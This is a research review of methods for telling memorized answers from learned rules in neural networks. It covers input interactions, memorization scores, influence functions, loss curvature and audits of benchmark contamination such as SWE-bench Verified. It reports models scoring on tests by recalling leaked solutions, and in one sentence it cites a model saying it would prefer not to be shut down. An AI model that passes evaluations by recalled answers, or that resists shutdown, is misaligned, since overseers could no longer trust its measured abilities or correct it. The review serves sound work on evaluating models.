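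The choice of word to predict also favours agreement. For each pair of models, the researchers picked the word with the best combined rank in the two models' predictions. Both models therefore tended to give it a high probability, so it is less surprising that their shared interactions mostly supported it.

### Shared interactions can be shared memories

Both 2026 studies treat an interaction as more reliable if different models share it. This makes sense if the models learned from separate data, because two models are unlikely to learn the same accidental pattern. But language models learn from much of the same public text. If the prompt is "To be, or not to be, that is the", most of them will predict "question" because the line appears many times in their training data. Any interactions they share on this prompt would be evidence that they memorized the same line.

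Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, so many of the models in the comparison had probably seen the WikiText articles that supplied the test sentences. Lou and colleagues didn't test whether overlapping training data explains the interactions the models share. Some of the models also have a common origin. For example, DeepSeek made one of them by fine-tuning a Llama model, so its similarity to LLaMA3-8B isn't evidence that the two converged independently.

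The problem is worse in the fine-tuning study, where the second model learned from the same examples as the first. If a comment with an unusual username has the wrong emotion label, both models could memorize the label through the username. Zhang and colleagues would then classify the interaction involving the username as generalizable. Their test can detect quirks of a single model, but it can't rule out that two models memorized the same thing.

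A better comparison would use models with published training data. Researchers could choose sentences that appear in the training data of both models, of only one, or of neither. If shared interactions mostly reflect general rules, they should be about as common in all three groups once the sentences are matched for difficulty. If they mostly reflect text that both models memorized, they should be most common for sentences that both models trained on.

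The measured order can also be too low when some words are excluded from the measurement, because those words stay visible to the model. In all three studies, the researchers measured at most about ten words or text segments per prompt. When a prompt had too many words, both studies by Lou and colleagues excluded articles, prepositions and conjunctions. In the line from *Hamlet*, that would exclude words such as "or" and "the", although their arrangement helps make the line recognizable.

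Yao Yan, who co-wrote the 2026 comparison, lists an affiliation with SymtrustAI.com. Zhang and colleagues cite the company's website, which advertises a platform for diagnosing AI models, as an example of how industry uses interaction-based explanations. This commercial interest is another reason to want replications from outside the group, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

### Which parts of a prompt trigger recall

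Other groups have studied verbatim recall, which avoids the problem of unknown memories because researchers can check a model's output against its training text. Their work suggests that recall usually depends on part of a prompt rather than all of it. That part may be a few distinctive tokens or may be spread over many.

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr et al., 2024) found that changing a few distinctive tokens early in a prompt could often corrupt the entire recalled continuation. It also identified an attention head that focused on rare tokens and seemed especially important for recall. These findings fit a lookup based on rare words better than a pattern that needs every word.

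Xiong and colleagues describe results in which longer prompts from a training document make a model more likely to continue it word for word. This seems to suggest that recall depends on many tokens, but a longer prompt is also more likely to contain a single token that identifies the document. If that token is equally likely to be anywhere in a 1,000-token document, the first 50 tokens include it 5% of the time and the first 500 include it half the time. Recall would then improve with length even though the trigger is a single token (order one).

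The order of an interaction can also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. According to Xiong and colleagues, models with larger vocabularies memorize more, particularly names, web addresses and unusual phrases, which often become single tokens. The same web address could be a first-order trigger in a model that reads it as one token and a tenth-order trigger in a model that splits it into ten.

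In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) provide the most direct recent measurement of how much context a model needs to recall memorized text. They studied 20 models from six families with known training data. They gave each model 32 tokens from its training data and counted the passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then looked for the smallest number of context tokens that still produced the whole continuation.

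In the Pythia and StarCoder models, half of the 32-token context or less was often enough to trigger a memorized passage, and larger models generally needed less than smaller ones. A trigger that involves all 32 tokens can't explain those cases. But the experiment doesn't show which of the tokens in the shorter context matter. A passage that needs 16 tokens might depend on two rare words among them or on all 16 together.

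Redundant triggers could also produce the cancellation that the hypothesis predicts. Suppose either half of a 32-token context raises the score as much as the whole context does. A negative AND interaction among all 32 tokens then corrects the double counting, as with "happy and excited", and the uncancelled ratio is one third. A memorized answer could thus have high-order, cancelling effects even when it doesn't conflict with any rule the model learned. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether different halves of the context work equally well, so how often this happens is unknown.

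Interactions would be feasible to measure for the shortest prompts that trigger memorized passages. If ten tokens are enough to produce a passage, 1,024 masked versions of the prompt cover every combination. Researchers could test the hypothesis on real memorized text by comparing these passages with new ones that the model predicts just as confidently. They should include code as well as prose, because code and similarly structured text made up about 74% of what the largest Pythia model memorized.

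Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the models' internal activity at the first layer. Later layers partly corrected the noise, but less well for memorized passages than for other text. This fragility is consistent with high-order interactions, but the noise affected every token at once, so the experiment can't show how many tokens the recall depended on.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues (2024) concluded that information distributed across the model's internal states triggers recall, and that the model also uses its general language ability to produce memorized text. Some words are easy to predict from grammar or the words just before them, so the model needn't have stored every word separately. Chen and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Lasy, Knees and Woltran, which found signs that a small model uses some components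 to start recall and others to continue it. Each recalled token becomes part of the context for the next, so later tokens may depend on different inputs from the first. Measuring only the first token, as the fine-tuning study did, could identify the inputs that start recall but would miss any others that sustain it.

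## Tracing answers to training examples with influence functions

A memorized lookup is an answer stored for particular training examples, so the most direct test for one is to remove those examples, retrain the network and see whether the answer changes. Interactions between inputs provide only indirect evidence of memorization. Methods that trace answers to training data measure or estimate the change in the answer, and they apply whether the stored answer depends on one word of the input or all of them.

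### The memorization score

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this dependence in image classifiers. The memorization score of a training image with label y is

P(network answers y, if trained with the image) − P(network answers y, if trained without it),

where each probability is the share of training runs, with different random starting points, that produce the answer y.

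Suppose 98 of 100 networks trained with an odd photograph of a bee label it correctly, but only 30 of 100 trained without it do. The photograph's score is 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68. For a typical photograph of a bee, the counts might be 99 and 97, which gives a score of 0.02, because networks can learn to recognize it almost entirely from other photographs of bees.

Retraining separately for every image in a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Out of 4,000 such networks, about 2,800 were trained on any given image and 1,200 weren't, so the same networks can be used to score every image. They trained 4,000 networks each for handwritten digits and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

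About 36% of the CIFAR-100 training images had scores above 0.25. In ImageNet, about 32% had scores of at least 0.3. Removing those ImageNet images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. The images with the highest scores were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorized training images that helped networks classify a particular test image. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended strongly on just one training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but most of the others were separate photographs that looked alike.

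A high score therefore doesn't prove that the network performs a lookup in the strict sense, because what it stores about one image can carry over to new ones. A low score doesn't rule out a lookup either, because if the training data contain two copies of an image, removing one changes little and both get low scores. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) warns that an example's influence on itself can be a poor measure of memorization when near-duplicates exist.

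### The influence-function formula

Nobody can afford to train thousands of versions of a large language model, so researchers estimate the effect of a training example from a single trained model. Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s. For a training example z and an output f, such as the log-probability of an answer, the influence is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

- **θ** is the list of the model's parameters after training.
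- **∇L(z, θ)** is the gradient of the loss on z. It gives the rate at which that loss rises as each parameter increases.
- **H**, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, allows large movements in directions where the loss is flat and only small ones where it is steep.
- **∇f(θ)ᵀ** converts the resulting change in the parameters into a change in the output.
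- **The minus sign** is there because giving z more weight moves the parameters towards a lower loss on z.

Dividing by the number of training examples, N, estimates the effect of adding one more copy of z or, with the sign reversed, of removing it.

The formula can be checked on a model with one parameter, θ, that learns the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The loss on each number is half its squared distance from θ, so θ is 3 and H is 1. For the number 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and the influence on θ is 3. The formula predicts that adding a second 6 would raise the average by 3/4 = 0.75, but the true rise is 0.6. It also predicts that removing the 6 would lower the average by 0.75, but the true fall is 1. The formula uses a straight line to approximate a curve, so it works best when one example is a small part of the data.

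The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss, which isn't true of large networks. The Hessian is also far too big to compute. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 billion trillion entries.

### Influence in models of different sizes

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation practical in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* by using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats a network's layers as independent and breaks each layer's part of the Hessian into small factors. They applied it to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and in most experiments they searched at least 10 million training passages.

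They checked the estimates against a more modest target than retraining, which is how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit z better while penalizing changes to its parameters and its outputs on the training data. They expected this target to miss major reorganizations during training. Grokking is one, so the method is poorly suited to showing how a model switches from stored answers to a rule.

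The passages that influenced small models mostly shared words with the prompt and answer, while those that influenced large models shared their themes. In one test, an AI assistant said it would prefer not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with this reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

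Influence was uneven but spread over many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. Because the search covered millions of passages, that 1% still included tens of thousands. A passage with an influence of 1 would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as likely, and none of the eight answers plotted for the largest model had a passage that strong. Grosse and colleagues concluded that typical answers don't come from memorizing a handful of passages.

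This generalization was limited by the order of phrases. A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero. So even when influence is spread across many texts, the model may have learned a one-way association instead of a fact it can use in either direction.

### Facts and procedures

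Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 40 factual questions with 40 simple mathematical reasoning questions for each of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations. For each question, they ranked the same 5 million training documents by influence.

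| Finding | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 2 questions | none |
| Slope questions with a general method in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next. When Ruis and colleagues tried questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, the correlation in influence between questions mostly disappeared. We would expect this pattern if the models learned a procedure from many worked examples and applied it to new numbers.

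However, Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and they found many intermediate answers in the sample that had little influence. But for 70% of the factual questions, the larger model's top 500 documents didn't contain the answer either, so a document's absence from the top of the ranking is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

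Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the information in the answer. But in the 35B model, the top documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. This complicates the idea that influence is concentrated in a few documents for recall and spread across many for reasoning.

Individual documents can influence a factual answer more than a reasoning answer, even when the factual answer's total influence is spread more evenly. Suppose ten documents each have an influence of 0.1 on a factual answer, while a reasoning answer has one document of 0.05 and five of 0.01. Every factual document is more influential than any reasoning document, but the top document supplies only 10% of the total for the factual answer and half of it for the reasoning answer. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model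 may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, though they also say that noise could explain the result. A test for recall would need to measure at least the size of each influence and its share of the total.

### Do the estimates find the right examples?

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection was that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

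Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus after removing all the sentences they could find with a certain property. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences evidently mattered for these questions, so a good influence estimate should rank those sentences highly.

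The researchers used small GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and tested four grammatical patterns as well as facts linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. On average, the estimates favoured the right sentences. But the share of correct sentences among the top ten reached 86% for the easiest grammatical pattern, 30% for the hardest, and 35% for facts. For the hardest pattern, which involves words like "himself", a keyword search scored 100%. Of the top sentences examined for facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both.

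Their retraining also produced a result that doesn't depend on influence estimates. The Wikipedia model originally answered correctly on about 660 of the facts they tested. Retrained without the sentences containing both names, and without many that contained only one, it still answered correctly on about 400 of these. Some of the sentences may have escaped the filter, and a model can sometimes produce the right answer from related facts or from which answers are common. So a correct factual answer doesn't always come from a stored copy of a sentence that states it.

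For the grammatical patterns, many of the other top sentences were relevant less directly. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studied this kind of support in a model with 67 million parameters and checked its method by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. The paper cautions that this check doesn't show that influence scores predict the size of the effect, and that the scores may miss sentences that matter only as a group.

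Other researchers have responded to the criticism by changing what the estimates are supposed to predict. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that two training runs on identical data produce different models, so removing an example changes the distribution of possible models. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate this change even when the loss has no unique minimum. In a small regression task, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A measure based on averages, such as the memorization score, would largely miss this effect.

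Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) differentiates through the entire training process instead of relying on the Hessian at the end. It almost exactly predicts the effects of removing training data. But according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the underlying calculation takes about as much computation as training the model and must be repeated for each question. Tracing the answers to a 1,000-question test would therefore take roughly as much computation as 1,000 training runs.

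So the evidence for broad patterns, such as the difference between factual and mathematical questions, is stronger than the evidence about any single answer. If an estimate that uses little compute ranks a document first, researchers still need to retrain the model without that document to find out whether the answer depended on it.

### Memorized passages during training

An example's influence can also change during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracked how tokens influence one another in the Pythia language models and concluded that an analysis at the end of training is incomplete.

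In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed passages that Pythia models could recite word for word. At a series of saved stages of training, they simulated one more training step that included a given passage. They then scored how closely that passage's own contribution to the update matched the direction that would make the model better at predicting it, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

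In the 1-billion-parameter model, the match was about 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, 0.25 for those that appeared up to five times, and 0.18 for passages the model couldn't recite. Updates from other training data tended to erase the frequently repeated passages but had little effect on the rare ones. Eichin and colleagues suggest that this is why some passages need many repetitions to stay memorized and others don't.

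These figures come from only 32 passages per group. They also depend on the optimizer, which rescales each parameter's update. Under plain gradient descent with tiny steps, the match would be close to 1 for every passage. Still, this method starts with passages the model has definitely memorized, which none of the studies of input interactions in language models did.

### Interactions among training examples

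Adding up the influence of single examples fails when they duplicate one another. Suppose two near-identical photographs of a frog, A and B, help a network recognize a third. The network's score for "frog" on the third photograph is −1.0 if it trained on neither, 2.0 if it trained on either one, and 2.2 if it trained on both. Removing only A or only B lowers the score by 0.2, so each looks unimportant, but removing both lowers it by 3.2. The AND formula gives the pair an interaction of

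2.2 − 2.0 − 2.0 + (−1.0) = −2.8.

The negative value shows that the two photographs are redundant. If each photograph had helped little alone but the two had helped a lot together, the interaction would have been positive.

Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to look for such interactions in CIFAR-10. The variables were the 50,000 training images, and "masking" an image meant leaving it out of training. The output was the network's score for the correct category of a test image minus its highest score for a wrong one. Each measurement therefore required a separately trained network. They used results from 300,000 networks that others had already trained, each on a random half of the images. They analysed 60 test images.

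The redundant pairs Butler and colleagues show are mostly images that closely resemble each other and the test image. The pairs that mattered more together often had complementary features, or came from different categories and together helped the network separate those categories. Butler and colleagues call their selection rule a heuristic, and one pair it selected as complementary consisted of redundant images of birds. They presented the results as pictures and didn't retrain networks without the selected pairs to confirm the effects. They also had less than a fifth as much data per variable as the smallest amount they used in their text experiments.

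Two methods include such interactions in their estimates. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of training examples and reports much better results than earlier influence methods. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) also covers larger groups, and proves that redundant or complementary groups can produce high-order interactions that can still be described compactly. For example, if any one of ten copies of a document is enough to teach the answer, a single OR interaction can replace 1,023 AND interactions.

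These are interactions among training examples, and they don't show how many parts of a prompt trigger the answer. A model could learn to respond to one rare name from ten redundant documents, which would be a high-order effect among documents but a first-order effect among words. It could also learn an exact match on ten words from a single document.

### Measuring both on the same examples

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured both input interactions and memorization scores on the same examples. Two come close.

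*Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether networks memorized a distinctive feature that appeared in only one training image. It compared memorization with an estimate of how much training on each image influenced the network's answer for that image. For handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.43 across the 15 images with the highest influence and the 15 with the lowest. The correlation was not strong for photographs or pictures of clothing, where networks often memorized the feature even in images with low influence. A network can therefore memorize one feature of a training image without depending much on the image as a whole.

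*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) planted invented words in the training data of a text classifier. One word determined the label by itself, two others were interchangeable, and another two determined it only together. AND interactions identified the interchangeable words but not the other kinds. The word that worked alone pushed the probability so close to 1 that its own effect couldn't be separated from its interactions with other words, so an extremely confident answer can hide how a model uses its inputs.

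The missing experiment could use CIFAR-100, for which Feldman and Zhang published their memorization scores. Researchers would train 100 new networks on random 70% samples, so that about 70 had seen each image and 30 hadn't. They would choose 2,000 images with scores across the full range, divide each into ten patches, and measure all the AND interactions in every network. This would require running the networks about 205 million times on small images, which is feasible. For each image and network, they would calculate the average order of the interactions and the uncancelled ratio, then test whether either measure predicts the memorization score.

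Difficulty is hard to control for. The networks label nearly all their training images correctly, so an image's memorization score is close to one minus the accuracy on that image of networks that never trained on it. If researchers used that accuracy to measure difficulty, controlling for it would remove almost all the variation in the score they wanted to predict. They could instead ask people to rate how difficult each image is, but it would be better to compare the image's interactions in networks that trained on it and networks that didn't, which keeps difficulty constant. If memorization causes high-order interactions, training on an image should increase the share of these interactions most for images with high memorization scores.

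Scoring only difficult images would make the problem worse. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) saved computation by estimating memorization for only the hardest 5% of its training examples. That is reasonable for comparing datasets, but here the researchers would also need easy and moderately difficult images.

Confidence also affects the uncancelled ratio. Training on an image usually raises the network's score for it, which could raise the ratio even if memorization also added effects that cancel. The researchers should therefore compare networks that give the correct label similar log odds. If only 30% of networks recognize an image without training on it, about nine of the 30 that hadn't seen it would get it right, which is one reason to train as many as 100.

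They should also analyse mislabelled images separately, to avoid confusing memorization with the conflict that a wrong label creates. If correctly labelled images with high scores had more high-order or cancelling interactions than lower-scoring images classified with equal confidence, that would be much better evidence that the measure detects memorization. They would have to add or remove near-duplicates from the training data together, or the scores for those images would be too low.

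Researchers could run a similar experiment with small language models, since *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* shows that it is feasible to train hundreds of them. They could add a different random selection of invented facts to each model's training data, so that every fact is present for some models and absent for others. Including some facts once and others many times, in identical or varied wording, would also show whether the interactions depend on how the model came to memorize the answer.

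## Could interaction signals flag models that pass tests by recall?

An auditor can rarely retrain a commercial language model to find out whether it recalled an answer, so a practical test has to work on the finished model. Researchers already have several ways to look for contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, which has undermined at least one major benchmark. To be useful, an interaction signal would have to outperform these methods or work where they don't.

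### The SWE-bench Verified case

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests it can't see. The original programmers' fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data. Brand and Denain of the research group Epoch AI rate the contamination risk as high.

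In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of faulty problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", but the problem description never mentions that name.

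The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 could see the original fix, so OpenAI also checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models under test reproduced original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some problems. Gemini recited the fix for a problem, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID number.

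A model that can recite a fix on request doesn't necessarily use it when it takes the test. The flawed problems provide more direct evidence of recall during the test, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of Django, the software it was repairing. It didn't work this out from the description, though it may have known it from Django's release notes rather than the benchmark.

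Flawed problems can therefore serve the same purpose as planted errors in label-noise experiments. If a question doesn't contain enough information to determine the required answer, a correct answer suggests that the model already had some of the missing information. It could also be a lucky guess, or the tests could be too lenient.

Models can also look up answers during a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that its version of the test deletes each project's later history because it contains the human solutions. A model that copied a fix from that history would be reading it from its input, so a test for memorization wouldn't necessarily detect the copying.

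### When leaked answers don't explain the score

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked whether memorization explained the model's scores on three versions of SWE-bench. Another Claude model compared each solution with the original fix and estimated the probability of memorization. It looked for signs such as distinctive comments and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every problem with a flagged solution from any of the models being compared. At its reference threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark but narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points.

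In one case, the model worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original one at the end. An audit that must label this answer either recalled or computed will be partly wrong. The same problem arises with the four-digit addition model that computed a sum before replacing it with a memorized answer.

Anthropic also found contamination in BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools. It scored 24.0% without tools or extended reasoning, although some responses contained long deductions from what it already knew. When Anthropic counted only responses of up to 5,000 tokens, the score fell to 15.1%. Anthropic considers this a better upper bound on memorization.

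### Reworded and fresh questions

A simple way to check for recall is to change a question so that the memorized answer is wrong. Anthropic did this with CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts from scientific papers, after finding most of the test's questions and answers in Mythos Preview's training data. It altered 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. So unless the altered questions were easier, the models weren't relying much on memorized answers.

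A memorized method may still work after small changes to a problem, so the kind of change matters. Xiong and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues gave models math problems that resembled ones from their training data but required a different strategy, and the models failed to solve them. Simply rewording the original problems might not have revealed this weakness.

Some questions are hard to alter without changing their difficulty. Anthropic found that its training data contained many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on material such as textbooks and university exams. It couldn't create enough comparable variants to estimate the effect on scores, so it left the results out of the system card.

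Testing a model on new questions avoids this problem. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Anthropic had finished collecting Mythos Preview's training data, and the model scored 97.6% on it, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview can't have memorized that year's solutions, though it may have learned methods from earlier problems.

But a new test can have its own faults. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, and its checks found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro. It later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Once new questions are published, later models can also train on them.

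### Tests based on probabilities

A model usually has lower loss on text it was trained on, so some detectors check for contamination by measuring the model's loss on a test question or answer. One of them, Min-K%, uses only the tokens the model rates least likely, because a model that memorized a passage should assign even those a fairly high probability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that Min-K% works less well on paraphrased material, and that no single method detects every kind of contamination.

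Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated. They fine-tuned the models on a random half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then used AUROC to measure how well the detectors separated these questions from the other half. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen leaked question gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50%.

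For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, several simple detectors averaged about 73%. A method called LiRA reached 89%, but it assumes that the auditor knows what kind of data the model trained on. Wang and colleagues then gave the model further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. Detection became harder with nearly every method, even when the new training data contained no test questions. Much of the unfair advantage remained:

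| Fine-tuning data | Reinforcement learning | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.4% |
| Clean plus leaked questions | None | 47.2% |
| Clean | Clean | 40.5% |
| Clean plus leaked questions | Clean | 45.6% |

In a second experiment, the researchers took models that already reasoned well and, as the last stage of training, trained them on leaked questions with written reasoning. The scores rose sharply, but almost all the detectors did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on the half of the questions they hadn't seen, so the two halves looked alike. Some of what the models learned from the leaked questions evidently carried over to similar ones, which makes it harder to attribute all of the improvement to recall.

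False alarms are another weakness of these tests. Xiong and colleagues point out that auditors can't train an identical model without the suspect question, so they can't properly estimate how often a test will wrongly flag a model. They cite a recommendation to use such tests on whole datasets instead of single examples. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that the signals may also become much weaker for text a model saw during pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text.

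### Loss curvature

Someone with access to a model's weights can look for memorization in the loss curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. A memorized example tends to have high curvature in a few directions. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that these directions differ from one example to the next. They therefore look flat when averaged over many examples, while directions that many examples share keep a higher curvature.

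Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature components from three layers of the language model OLMo-2 7B. The share of memorized passages the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, but it became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. They did the same with an image classifier trained on data with 10% random labels. The share of memorized labels it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and after the edit it gave the true category for 66.5% of those images.

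An auditor could run a benchmark before and after such an edit and suspect recall wherever the model loses the correct answer. The results for other abilities show why this would cause false alarms:

| Task for the edited language model | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
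| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

One school mathematics problem asks for the total number of sheep when Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorized arithmetic problems or relies on specialized components to calculate precisely. If it relies on such components, an auditor using this test would mistake a generalizing computation for recall.

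### How an interaction audit could work

The closest published work on interactions seems to be the fine-tuning study by Zhang and colleagues, who suggest using interactions to decide when to stop training. They tracked overfitting on ordinary datasets, not on leaked benchmark questions, so their results don't show how reliably the signal would detect recall. An audit designed to measure this could have five steps:

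1. Collect suspected questions and unseen questions of the same type and difficulty, all with short answers.
2. In each question, choose about ten words to mask, including the names, numbers and unusual phrases, and run the model on all 1,024 masked versions.
3. Calculate the average order of the interactions and the uncancelled ratio, using the log odds of the model's original answer as the score.
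4. Choose a threshold using half of the unseen questions and measure the false-alarm rate on the other half. Only then apply it to the suspected questions.
5. Give the model several altered versions of both flagged and unflagged questions, and check whether its accuracy drops more on the flagged ones.

Measuring 200 suspected and 200 unseen questions would take about 410,000 runs of the model, which is practical for short prompts. The auditor would also have to match the two sets for difficulty. The model's own accuracy is a poor guide to difficulty because recall raises it. The accuracy of models that predate the benchmark would be a better guide, although those models may struggle with different questions. The auditor should also compare answers that the model gives with similar confidence, since confidence affects the uncancelled ratio.

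One wrong answer to an altered question is weak evidence of recall. Even a model that normally gets 80% of such questions right will fail at least three out of five about 6% of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger if the model repeatedly gives the old answer to a question whose correct answer has changed.

Wang and colleagues' method would be a good test of the audit, because choosing the leaked half of a benchmark at random makes the two halves about equally difficult on average. Researchers should start with models that answer directly, then try models that reason first. They should also include correct answers that the model could have produced without the leak, or they would only learn whether the audit detects recall on questions too hard for the model. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends recording how an audit was calibrated, its false positives, the auditor's access and how long the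 benchmark had been public when the model's training data ended. These details would help researchers compare an interaction audit with other detectors.

### Why many flagged answers would be false alarms

Suppose a model gives 1,000 correct answers and recalled 200 of them. An audit detects 80% of recalled answers and wrongly flags 20% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
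| Recalled | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Computed | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Half of the flagged answers are false alarms, even though the detector classifies 80% of all answers correctly. If the model had recalled only 50 answers, the audit would flag 40 of them and wrongly flag 190 others, so about 83% of the flags would be false.

These detection rates are invented, but they aren't pessimistic. If the scores for leaked and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width, the rates correspond to an AUROC of about 88%, close to LiRA's result before reinforcement learning. At the same false-alarm rate, an audit using one of the simpler detectors, with an AUROC of 73%, would find only about 52% of recalled answers, and about 61% of its flags would be false.

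A second test, such as changing the numbers in each question, would help if it made different mistakes. If it also flagged 80% of recalled answers and 20% of computed ones, and its errors were independent of the first test's, both tests would flag 128 recalled and 32 computed answers, so 80% of the answers flagged by both would be recalled. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a question that requires a complicated calculation could produce high-order interactions and also be easy to get wrong when the numbers change.

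### When the order is misleading

In the sheep problem, an interaction audit could flag a model that computes the answer and pass one that recalls it. To compute 260, a model must combine the facts that Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The correct rule therefore depends on several parts of the question together, while a model that memorized the problem might need only the words "Charleston" and "sheep".

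Comparing the question with unseen questions of the same type would reduce the first mistake, because the correct rules for those questions should have similarly high orders. It would help less with the second, because recall triggered by one distinctive phrase has a low order, like the rare-word lookup. For instance, Gemini reproduced a memorized SWE-bench fix from a single identifier.

The masked runs could still be useful if the auditor looked at which words matter rather than how many. Without the number 20, nobody can calculate the total number of sheep. If the model still gives 260 a high probability when that number is masked, it is probably recalling the answer, whatever the order of the interaction. Anthropic's BrowseComp check similarly removed the search tools that the model would normally need. Such a check requires far fewer than 1,024 runs, but the auditor has to know which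 information is essential. It also won't work for a fact such as the capital of France, where the model has to rely on memory.

### Models that reason before answering

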